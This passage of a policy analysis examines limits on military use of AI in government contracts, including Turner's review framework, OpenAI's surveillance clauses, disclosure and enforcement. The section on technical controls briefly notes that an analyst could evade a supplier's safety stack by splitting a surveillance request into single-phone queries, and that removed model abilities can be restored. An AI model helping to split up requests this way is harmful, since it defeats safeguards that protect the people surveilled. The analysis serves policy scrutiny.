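| Google's reported terms | Not clearly forbidden | Not clearly forbidden | The government, in the first instance |
| Turner's Standard 1 | Probably allowed | **Probably forbidden** | The company's reviewers, whom its leaders can overrule |

Turner deliberately sets no minimum time for approving a strike. One minute might be enough for a rocket launcher in an empty desert, while ten might be too few for an apartment block. The disadvantage is that a buyer can't be sure in advance how quickly it may approve strikes. To reduce this uncertainty, the framework would have the military disclose its legal analysis of how it will use the system, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

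The army could also meet the standard by hiring more officers. A hundred officers could again give each of the 6,000 targets ten minutes. Standard 1 therefore protects the quality of each decision but does not limit the number of strikes, so an engineer who objects to bombing on that scale would need a different rule.

### Defining AI weapons by how they behave

The bans on autonomous weapons miss the targeting example because they depend on how far a machine acts alone. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a definition based on what a system does. Military AI would need extra oversight if it met two criteria:

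1. The system needs machine learning to function, and the machine learning brings risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. At least one function that needs machine learning helps to make decisions about lethal force, or gives advice on them, with some degree of autonomy. It doesn't matter whether a person oversees the system.

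One objection to definitions based on autonomy is that they can be too narrow or too broad. One influential proposal counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can expand its own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which excludes nearly everything that armies have deployed. Critics of the American definition complain that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A weapon's autonomy can also change during a mission, because some drones switch between attacking on an operator's command and attacking by themselves.

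Simmons-Edler and colleagues also point out that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure, which is a good reason to regulate AI recommendations as well as weapons. Their criteria would cover the targeting example even at 600 targets a day, before the workload became extreme.

However, the criteria require the same extra oversight for the version with 600 targets as for the one with 6,000. The difference would appear only if the follow-up tests measured how well officers spot the model's mistakes at each pace. Meeting the criteria also doesn't mean that anyone has to stop using the system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want countries to develop shared testing standards rather than adopt a single fixed rule on human approval. They would ban only a few uses outright, including AI control over nuclear launches and AI that gives orders to soldiers. The Senate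 committee's draft contains a similar ban on nuclear launch decisions.

The label "behaviour-based" is also slightly misleading, because the definition's first criterion depends on the technology inside the weapon. That criterion leaves out the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s that hunts for radar signals by itself, on the grounds that simple tracking functions are predictable. Leaving it out makes sense if the worry is unreliable AI, but does not help an engineer who believes a person must decide on every attack, whether or not the weapon contains a neural network.

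Definitions based on degree of autonomy also have a practical advantage, because an inspector can often tell from a weapon's design whether it can attack without an operator. Predicting how a neural network will behave in a new environment is much harder. But the design may not determine how the weapon is classified. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, counts as semi-autonomous only because an operator makes the final decision. Just Security recommends tightening the Pentagon's existing definitions instead of replacing them, partly because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

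The two approaches work better together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria are good for deciding which systems to inspect, and would stop a supplier from avoiding scrutiny by adding an approval button. A rule about each attack, like Turner's, is better for deciding what to forbid. A separate ban on autonomous attacks against people, as the Red Cross proposes, would cover older weapons like the Harpy if someone used them against people.

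### The case for automatic missile defence

A ban on every weapon that acts without a human decision would also cover some that few people want to give up. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and could die waiting for an officer to decide on each interception. There is less need for a person to judge each shot because the missile has nobody on board and the interceptor operates in a limited area for a short time.

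Turner's Standard 1 exempts automated defences that respond to "incoming weapons or munitions". Directive 3000.09 still requires appropriate human judgement over such systems, but exempts them from the senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack equipment rather than people, and they are defending a staffed base, a crewed vehicle or ship, or a deployed drone. The Red Cross position does not rule out missile defence that stays within its limits on targets, place and time.

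Anthropic's public statement contains no such exception, so its ban on fully autonomous weapons could cover an automatic interceptor, depending on whether a supervising operator counts as being in the loop. The omission may have mattered little for Claude, but an engineer who copies Anthropic's wording into a contract for other kinds of AI should add an exception.

The exception should be narrow, because a defensive system can kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The directive lets supervised defensive systems attack "materiel" without senior review, and that word could include an aircraft with a crew. Turner's phrase "weapons or munitions" is tighter, although someone might call a crewed bomber a weapon. A clearer exception would cover only missiles, shells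 and uncrewed aircraft or boats that are already attacking. A human would then have to decide whether to fire back at the launch site, since there may be people there.

### Mass surveillance

Anthropic's ban on surveillance rests on a different argument from its ban on weapons. The company worries that the models would be good at watching people, not that they are too unreliable to do it. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic therefore wanted to forbid mass domestic surveillance even where the law still allows it, while permitting lawful foreign intelligence work.

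OpenAI took longer to address purchased data. Its contract, as announced at the end of February 2026, barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The Pentagon could still argue that monitoring under any rule at all was constrained. SiliconANGLE (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, explained that the reference to "private information" also did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers.

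On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

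The March wording improves on the February wording. Suppose a military office buys location records for every phone in Chicago and asks the model to list everyone who attended a protest. Under the February wording, a government lawyer could argue that purchased records were not private information. That argument no longer works because the March wording names such data.

"Intentionally" still narrows the ban. If the office searches a large foreign dataset for a suspected spy's contacts and the model also produces profiles of 400 Americans, the office could say that it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance because it didn't set out to monitor them. If it runs the same search every week, it knows that Americans will appear, but the clause does not settle whether knowing this counts as intending it. A ban on "knowing" use would cover the repeated searches, and a ban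 that also applied to accidental collection would cover the first search too.

"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean only that the parties believe their ban fits with the law, in which case it applies even to surveillance the law permits. Or it could mean that the ban goes no further than the law, so that it forbids only what is already illegal and would forbid less if Congress or the courts allowed more surveillance. The clause about purchased data favours the first meaning, since the government can often buy such data legally and the second meaning would leave little reason to mention it. A supplier who wants the first meaning could remove the doubt by adding "whether or not the law permits it".

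The presidential memorandum of June 2026 has a similar weakness. The White House told national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which still permits any surveillance that is lawful and authorised. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's promises to keep AI use "consistent with" constitutional rights as lip service. A "should not" like the one in Google's agreement would weaken a surveillance ban further, because the buyer could treat it as advice.

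OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two new clauses contains this promise. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

Standard 2 of Turner's framework describes the forbidden output instead of relying on words such as "surveillance" and "intentionally". The company's AI could not use bulk data to produce profiles, risk scores or threat assessments of people unless investigators already had specific facts about each person, or already knew that person to be a party to an armed conflict. "Bulk data" includes purchased records and material scraped from the internet. The Chicago list would break this rule even if a court had approved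 the purchase of the data, because attending a protest is not evidence against anyone.

Standard 2 would also protect the 400 Americans in the foreign dataset. Its rules apply however the data about them was acquired, and analyzing an individual's data requires a judge's order. It would give the same protection to everyone on US soil, including foreign students and tourists. OpenAI's clause covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", and in American surveillance law a US person is generally a citizen or a permanent resident.

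Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans cover only domestic surveillance, so they do not protect foreigners abroad. Standard 2 gives them a weaker version of its protection. It generally forbids untargeted profiling and bars an agency from starting to analyse a person solely because of ethnicity, religion or political expression. It allows statistics that identify nobody, analysis of named people under lawful authority, and openly acknowledged government data analysis for purposes other than intelligence. As with Standard 1, the company's reviewers would interpret it.

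The exceptions for war zones are harder to reconcile. One permits bulk analysis that helps distinguish fighters from civilians, as long as nobody uses it "to expand the pool of potential targets". Another allows AI to identify previously unknown individuals during authorised military operations, provided that any later use of force complies with Standard 1. An army could use this second exception to draw the 600 daily targets from a whole population's phone records, even though this would expand the pool. Standard 1 would then be the only protection for those targets, and it would depend on what an officer could find out about each person in ten minutes.

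## What would have to be disclosed to the public?

Critics could criticise the wording of OpenAI's ban on surveillance in detail because OpenAI had published the clause. They can't do this for most of its competitors. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and a start-up called Reflection, on its classified networks. The Pentagon said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" and gave some figures on how many of its staff use AI, but did not release the contracts.

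In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Defense Secretary for the full terms of all eight agreements, in unclassified form as far as possible. In a letter to the seven suppliers other than OpenAI, she argued that nobody could assess any safeguards without seeing the whole contract.

A company's description of its contract is a poor substitute for the text, even when the description is sincere. Before OpenAI amended its agreement in March, two employees, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak, defended it in public. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Mulligan said the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance but did not reply when asked which clause did so. Barak could not point to a clause on bulk data and said that OpenAI and the department shared the interpretation, but an unwritten understanding may not last when officials change.

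### Who has asked for what

Much of the proposed disclosure would go to legislators, not the public. In February 2026, Common Cause (2026), which campaigns for accountable government, and two other groups asked Congress to obtain the terms under negotiation and the legal analysis behind the "all lawful purposes" standard. They also wanted regular reports to Congress on the AI in classified systems and the policies governing it. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, senators wrote to AI companies that spring to ask what duty a supplier would have to tell Congress about unlawful use of its product.

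Others want the information to reach staff or the public. According to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, worker groups including the Alphabet Workers Union asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to tell their workers about contracts with immigration and border agencies. Toh and Ayoub (2026) call for public summaries of high-impact military AI systems, with links to the purchase records, in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice. In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) wants suppliers to publish which protections their government contracts include and which they waived.

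| Information | Who would see it | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| A contract's existence and the buyer | The public; staff, for immigration and border agencies | Toh and Ayoub; worker groups |
| The contract's text | The public and Congress | Warren |
| Permitted uses | The public, through company reports; Congress, through Pentagon reports | Ryan; Common Cause |
| Legal analysis or weapons review | Congress; the supplier's cleared reviewers | Common Cause; Turner's framework |
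| Test results | The public | Toh and Ayoub |
| Incidents | Congress, if the use was unlawful; the supplier's AI staff, as a count of suspended customers | Senators, as a question to suppliers; Turner's framework |
| Waivers | Congress, for weapons that skip a Pentagon review; the public, for protections dropped from a contract | Existing law and several bills; Ryan |

The proposals on incidents are the least developed. A duty to report unlawful use would not cover a strike that hit the wrong building through a lawful mistake, even if a model had helped to select the target. Engineers might learn more from such a mistake than from a deliberate breach.

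### The legal analysis behind "any lawful use"

Publishing a contract that allows any lawful use would reveal little about its limits, because those limits depend on how government lawyers read the law. Suppose the lawyers conclude that an officer who spends one minute on each proposed target has taken enough care to protect civilians. That conclusion would appear in a legal memorandum or a weapons review (a state's check on whether it can lawfully use a new weapon) rather than in the contract.

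Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons but not to publish the reviews. The United States is not a party and reviews weapons under its own policies. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would require two legal reviews by statute, one before development and another before the weapon enters service. An official could temporarily waive the second review during a conflict, even for more than a year. The Pentagon would report each year to the congressional defence committees on how it was applying the law, but would not have to publish the reviews. Liang notes that the draft defence bill a Senate committee approved in June largely follows this text.

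Congress already receives some information about reviews. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a provision of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to send congressional committees a yearly list, until 2029, of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, refused or exempted from senior review, and of those still under review. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the following year's law, extended the list to weapons that failed a legal review, were exempted from one or are still undergoing one, but it does not entitle legislators to the lawyers' reasoning.

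*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would give a supplier's top lawyer and security-cleared reviewers access to the legal memoranda and weapons reviews for the intended uses if the contract allowed any lawful use. The public would still not see these documents. A government could go further by publishing each review's conclusion and conditions while withholding the performance data. For example, it could disclose that a drone is lawful only against vehicles in areas without civilians.

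### Waivers and tests

The Pentagon must now also tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives a requirement of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would cut the deadline for a similar notice to five days and require it to cover the safeguards and the expected mission too. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require such a notice to include evidence that the system makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions.

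Under the existing law, the notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. A committee could publish the main part, but the provision doesn't require it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a similar duty to notify the committees of changes to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for them. That duty matters to anyone relying on a contract whose limits come from the directive.

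The Pentagon has been less forthcoming about tests. After it awarded contracts to four AI companies in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked how officials had checked the models. According to *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he had always discussed testing in that job, without revealing anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people to talk about this."

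Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon's main testing office to cover more AI programmes and keep publishing its annual unclassified reports. But the Pentagon can't publish test results it doesn't have, and they warn that suppliers' ownership of key data can stop the military from testing what it has bought. A contract would therefore also have to give the military a right to that data.

### What the Intercept's lawsuit revealed

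The fullest public record of the AI companies' contracts came from a lawsuit. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request US government records, but it exempts classified information and trade secrets, which can leave very little to disclose. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reported that when a news site asked the Air Force Research Laboratory about a generative AI contract, it received page after page of blacked-out text.

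The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the pages cover the agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, along with some later amendments.

Besides supplying a model, the companies had agreed to have their engineers and policy experts join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. The companies would also forecast the risks of their future models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on what the technology could soon do. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats to guide their development. All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis,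 cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

Under an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, the company would place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. An engineer who joined to improve a chatbot might want to know whether the job could include such a posting.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told the Intercept that the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on AI for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published language doesn't quite prove this, because "autonomous systems" could include a drone that delivers supplies, and a clause that permits a kind of work doesn't show that anyone did it. The documents do show that the companies promised continuing advice and expertise, so they can't easily claim to have no influence over how the military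 uses AI.

The government blacked out the descriptions of work added in later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. That section might have helped outsiders judge the company's public promises. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which may include one.

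A disputed passage in one version of OpenAI's contract referred to "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this version was an early draft from the Pentagon and that it rejected the language. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the request that produced the document had excluded drafts, and the government's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, and days after that said the document was not the final version.

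OpenAI's account may well be right. The Pentagon also says that no active contract with the company contains the phrase. But when the Intercept published its story in September 2026, neither side had produced the correct text and the government had blacked out the matching section of the later February contract, so the public could not check either denial.

### Turner's yearly report

Under Turner's framework, the reviewers who check government contracts would report once a year to all staff who develop, deploy or support the AI in question. They would give the number of contracts reviewed, by type of agency and level of classification, and the number that complied, needed changes or broke the rules. They would also report how many times secrecy had prevented all the reviewers from assessing a case, and how many times someone had restricted their access.

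The most important figure is the number of times leaders overrode the reviewers. If reviewers found that a contract broke the rules and the chief scientist or chief executive went ahead anyway, that leader would have to explain the decision to them in writing, and they would then vote on whether they still disagreed. Suppose this happened with two contracts, and the reviewers accepted the explanation for one. Staff would learn that leaders had overridden two findings, who had made each decision, and that the reviewers still objected to one. They would not see the findings or the explanations, so they might not know whether a dispute concerned a town police camera or a bombing campaign.

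Turner would keep those details legally privileged. A company lawyer would attend the reviewers' discussions so that they counted as confidential legal advice, which opponents in a lawsuit generally can't obtain. The company could choose to release parts of the record to defend itself. This may not work as well as Turner hopes, because a lawyer's presence does not by itself make a discussion privileged. American courts can also order a company that releases the helpful parts to release related material. If the plan does work, the family of someone killed in a strike might never see the warning the company's leaders overrode.

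The privilege was partly a concession to make the framework acceptable to Google, and it gives reviewers some freedom to be blunt. There seems to be less reason to keep the yearly figures inside the company. Turner already excludes classified and contractually confidential details from them, so publishing them would do little harm beyond embarrassment. The report is also likely to leak if thousands of staff receive it, and an official release would be more reliable than a leak.

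Anyone assigned to a covered deployment could ask whether it complied and get an answer within ten business days, which would be more useful to individual engineers than the yearly totals. If leaders had overridden a finding, the engineer would learn which standard the deployment broke and who had approved it, and the company could not require the engineer to keep working on it as a condition of employment. But a job applicant could not ask, and someone who trains the underlying model might not count as assigned to any deployment.

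### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of this. Suppose tests show that a targeting model often mistakes covered lorries for missile launchers. An enemy who read the results could use covered lorries as decoys. Details of the model's sensors would help the enemy hide from them, and even dates and delivery addresses could reveal where the military planned to use a system. Companies also worry that rivals could learn about their prices and designs, and that attackers could study the safeguards to defeat them.

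The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for operations and performance than for rules. The Pentagon already publishes Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI published several of its use restrictions without releasing its prices or the design of its models. A foreign army would learn almost nothing from a clause that forbids using purchased data to profile Americans.

Publishing targeting rules can help an enemy, however. An enemy who knows that a drone needs an operator's approval has more reason to jam its radio link, and one who knows that the software never proposes occupied buildings might hide launchers in apartment blocks. Armies keep many rules of engagement secret for this reason. But they already accept some of this risk by openly promising to follow the laws of war, which an enemy can also exploit by hiding among civilians. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general limit,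 such as requiring a person's judgement on every attack, and show exact thresholds and technical settings only to reviewers with security clearance.

Some of the remaining information could be released after a delay. The Pentagon could publish a test result once it had fixed the weakness, or a waiver once the operation had ended. The release date would have to be set in advance, or officials could keep postponing it. Engineers couldn't learn from delayed records what a system is doing this month, but they could see whether the buyer had kept its earlier promises.

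For information that must stay secret, Ryan proposes that legislators create independent bodies of security-cleared technical experts to check that contractual safeguards work in classified deployments. Without a check like this, Ryan argues, oversight depends on trusting the executive. The digital rights group EFF raised a similar objection to OpenAI's reliance on technical checks, writing that "secret agreements and technical assurances" have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

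Turner's framework provides for a similar disclosure inside the company. Two or three cleared reviewers would examine classified deployments and give their colleagues an unclassified summary. They might report, for instance, that a system failed the standard on human control and broadly explain why. If most of the reviewers doubted the summary, they could appoint another cleared person to write a second one. Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify these summaries because they are the company's own judgements. The government might disagree, because a document that repeats classified information is itself classified. Turner expects such disputes and would have the company pay for outside lawyers to represent the reviewer.

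Reviewers who answer to a legislature would be more convincing than the supplier's own employees. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. The public would still have to trust what reviewers with security clearances say they saw, but those reviewers would have no stake in the sale.

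### What an engineer could check before starting

An engineer without clearance can start with public purchase records. Toh and Ayoub used these and other sources to list contracts with their purposes, dates, agencies and values. The list includes a 2024 contract worth up to $1.275 billion to develop Palantir's Maven Smart System for targeting and logistics, so an applicant to that team can learn that the product helps choose targets.

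The records have large gaps. Some military spending on AI is classified, and companies that sell through a consortium may not appear by name. Even an unclassified contract can be hard to find. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that people could see OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command only by logging in to the procurement database.

The engineer can ask the employer for the full text of the use restrictions, including definitions and every amendment. Some of it may be classified, but the company can choose to show any part withheld only for its own commercial confidentiality. The engineer should also ask where the model runs, whether the restrictions bind contractors who pass it on, and whether the job could involve a posting to a military command. Reading the text privately would not make the limits public, but it would be better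 than reading a summary, especially if the employer let the engineer show the text to a lawyer.

None of this would show whether the buyer obeys the limits. Even the supplier's cleared staff may be unable to tell, because people on classified networks can see only the information they need for their own task. Warren asked the seven suppliers what their cleared staff could see of the military's queries, data and results, and whether the company could stop a use that crossed a red line. An applicant could ask the employer the same questions.

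If the employer won't show the text, the engineer can ask for a written answer to a narrower question, such as whether the signed contract forbids using the model to propose people as targets. If the employer says that even this is secret, the limits are not public, and an engineer who made publication a condition of working can turn down the job for that reason alone.

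## What would make the limits binding?

An engineer who has read the full text of a limit still needs to know what would happen if the buyer broke it or the company's next chief executive wanted to drop it. The same sentence gives very different protection on a company's website, in a contract and in an Act of Congress. That protection depends on who can change the limit, who can enforce it, whether enforcement stops a breach or only penalizes it afterward, and whether the limit survives a change of leadership.

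| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Stops a breach or compensates for it | Survives new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The company | Nobody, in most cases | Neither | No |
| Contract terms | Both parties; the government can also end the contract | The supplier | Usually compensates, and late | Until the contract ends, though new officials may read it differently |
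| Technical controls | Whoever runs the model | The supplier, if it can reach the model | Can stop a breach | Only if new leaders keep them running |
| Turner's review body | The company's leaders, after 30 days' notice | The company's leaders; the reviewers advise | Can delay a contract | For at least 30 days |
| Supplier liability | Courts and Congress | Injured people | Compensates | Yes |
| Software licence | The copyright owner | The copyright owner | Can stop a private user; only compensates if the user is the US government | Only if new owners choose to enforce it |
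| National law | The legislature | Depends on the law | Can do either | Yes, until repeal |
| Treaty | Its parties, any of which can leave | Mainly other governments | Rarely stops a breach | Usually, but a new government can withdraw |

### Principles and pledges

A company can rewrite its own principles whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, recalls that seven leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to test powerful models before releasing them, and that most had quietly backed away from the promise by 2025. Anthropic later loosened its own policy on when a model is too dangerous to release. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Limits on military use face the same pressure, because a company that turns down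 a contract can expect a rival to take it.

Outsiders can do little when a company replaces its published principles. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, but openly announcing new principles is not deception. Staff and journalists can still quote the old principles, which may embarrass the company but does not oblige it to do anything.

### Contracts and late remedies

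A contract is harder to drop because the buyer has signed it too. But Tillipman explains that the US government, unlike an ordinary customer, can order changes to the work and end a contract simply because it wants to. Most federal contracts give suppliers some protection in return. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, supplies standard clauses, and the Contract Disputes Act lets suppliers challenge official decisions.

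Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements rather than ordinary government contracts. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was one. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. They fall outside both the rules for ordinary contracts and the Contract Disputes Act. If the two sides disagree, they have only the procedures they wrote into the agreement, subject to federal law.

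Suppose a contract bans domestic surveillance, and the military office in the earlier example uses the model to list the Chicago protesters anyway. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier would go through these steps:

1. It complains to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and usually has to keep supplying the model in the meantime.
2. It files a formal claim, which the contracting officer decides.
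3. If the officer rejects the claim, it appeals to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims.
4. If it wins, it usually receives money, months or years after the office made the list.

It isn't clear how much money the supplier would get, because the office paid its bills and the supplier may have lost nothing. The protesters suffered the harm, but they didn't sign the contract and generally can't sue under it. They would have to rely on privacy law and the Constitution, which protect them with or without the contract.

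The supplier might also struggle to prove a breach. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. Tillipman contrasts these with OpenAI's agreement, which refers to laws and policies that the government interprets. If government lawyers had already concluded that the Chicago list was lawful, OpenAI would have to dispute that interpretation with the government, which would apply it in practice at least until a court heard the case.

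Under an "other transaction" agreement, a supplier could negotiate a faster dispute process than the ordinary one, such as a ruling by a neutral arbitrator within 48 hours, or the right to suspend service to a single office until a dispute is resolved. But a Pentagon that insists on "any lawful use" seems unlikely to offer a fast process, and a supplier that fails to negotiate any procedure may not have even the ordinary one.

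The supplier could also end the contract, if it has negotiated that right. Tillipman considers this a weak remedy because the office would already have its list. Ending the contract would also take the model away from translators and supply clerks across the military, even if the supplier objected to only one office. And the government might not let the supplier leave, given how heavily commanders reportedly depended on Claude.

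A supplier that insists on limits can lose its other military business too. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but the company wants the full court to rehear the case (Frazier, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

### Technical controls

A technical control such as a supplier's safety stack could stop the office from getting its Chicago list by blocking the request. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, because it works at the moment of use.

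An analyst could get around these controls by asking about one phone at a time, which would hide the purpose of the Chicago list. The software could also refuse a legitimate request, such as a search for missing soldiers' phones after an ambush, because it looks like surveillance. Staff who read the requests might catch both mistakes, but only if they have security clearance and know enough about the operation.

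The buyer also has to accept the controls. In its January memo, the Pentagon told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering safety software as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's policies.

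If a contract allows any lawful use but the developer's safety stack blocks one, it is unclear which prevails. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

A supplier can avoid part of this dispute by deciding before the sale where each kind of work may run. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* sets out three tiers:

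- Tier 1: the company runs the model in its own cloud, where it can monitor use, update the safety stack and suspend customers.
- Tier 2: the model runs on machines at the customer's site, but a permanent network connection gives the company the same powers. The customer has to guarantee the connection and give cleared company staff access.
- Tier 3: the model runs on an air-gapped network, where the company has none of these powers.

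The company would allow targeting and profiling only in Tiers 1 and 2. Tier 3 customers could use AI for work such as translation, logistics and predicting when engines need repair. They would receive a narrow model for the specific task, not a general-purpose one. If engineers made the narrow model from a general one, they would have to remove its other abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile.

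That last condition is hard to judge. Researchers have repeatedly restored abilities that others had tried to remove from a model, sometimes with little extra training, and an army has more money than most researchers. Turner answers that an army that wants a targeting model would find it easier to get one elsewhere, which is plausible as long as other developers publish the weights of good models.

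The framework allows 72 hours to suspend a customer in Tiers 1 and 2, which is a long time in a bombing campaign. At 6,000 proposed targets a day, the army in the earlier example could process 18,000 in that time. A limit of an hour or two would suit targeting systems better, with the exception Turner already allows where a sudden cut-off would endanger personnel.

The framework also doesn't require the company to use this power over a customer with a negotiated contract, because the chief scientist and chief executive decide. It is stricter with agencies that buy through an ordinary cloud subscription, whose AI services the company "will" suspend while it investigates.

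### Reviewers who can advise but not block

Somebody inside the company has to decide what counts as a violation. Turner gives this job to a Defense AI Review Body of seven senior staff, whom the chief scientist would appoint. At least four would come from AI research and two from teams that work on defence or government business. The last would come from another field, such as the law of armed conflict.

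Before the company signed a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the reviewers would have ten business days to examine it and could take ten more. If they missed the deadline, the company could sign. If they found that the contract broke a standard, the company would have to wait only until its leaders started to fix the problem or wrote the explanation required for an override, even a bad one.

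The reviewers could make an override uncomfortable. They would count it in the yearly report, and if six of the seven still objected, or five in a case about targeting, they would send the dispute to a committee of the company's board. The committee would not have to act. Turner has since said that Google could negotiate away some of the framework's provisions, such as the appeal to the board.

The framework does give the reviewers a veto over one matter, the removal or weakening of the monitoring and suspension systems. They could also protest by resigning. If fewer than four members remained, the company would have to put new targeting and profiling contracts on hold until the chief scientist filled the seats. Four reviewers who resigned together could stop those contracts for up to 30 days, and each could tell the company's AI staff the general reason for leaving.

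Much of the remaining text is meant to stop leaders from quietly weakening the body. Reviewers would serve fixed terms, spend at least a fifth of their working time on the job and have at least four full-time staff. If the chief scientist left, the reviewers' chair would take over the power to appoint members. Leaders could still cut the budget or abolish the body, but they would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and explain why. If they abolished it, they would also have to disclose any unresolved findings.

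A new chief executive could therefore get rid of the whole framework in about a month. Staff would have that month to protest or resign, but nobody outside the company could make it keep the framework, so the framework is not a binding limit.

A company that wanted to bind its later leaders could put the limits in its corporate charter. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, changing the charter generally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board. The company could also give an independent trust a veto. Shareholders might still vote to drop the limits for profit. Gantt argues that Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes a costly red line harder to keep, because its directors will owe duties to shareholders. This seems to overstate the legal constraint, since courts give directors wide discretion and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation,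 a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But investors who dislike the directors' choices can vote to replace them.

### Supplier liability

A review body inside the company does nothing for people whom a military AI system has already harmed, but they may be able to sue the supplier. Turner's framework includes a warning to the company about *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, a case about a contractor that supplied interrogators to the US Army at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

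Three Iraqi former prisoners sued CACI in 2008, and a jury awarded them $42 million in 2024. According to the framework, a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2026 and held CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture. The court rejected CACI's arguments that it had acted under government direction and that the case raised a political question that judges should not decide. The prisoners could not sue the government.

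The case shows that a contractor can't always escape liability by pointing to its military customer, but an AI supplier wouldn't necessarily be liable for a bad strike. CACI had employees inside the prison, and the plaintiffs claimed that the company had joined a conspiracy. A developer whose model mistakes a house for a weapons store has not conspired with anyone, and may never learn about the strike if the model runs on an air-gapped network. American courts also disagree about contractors' liability in war. In 2009 a different appeals court threw out similar Abu Ghraib claims against CACI and another company. Turner acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a comparable theory.

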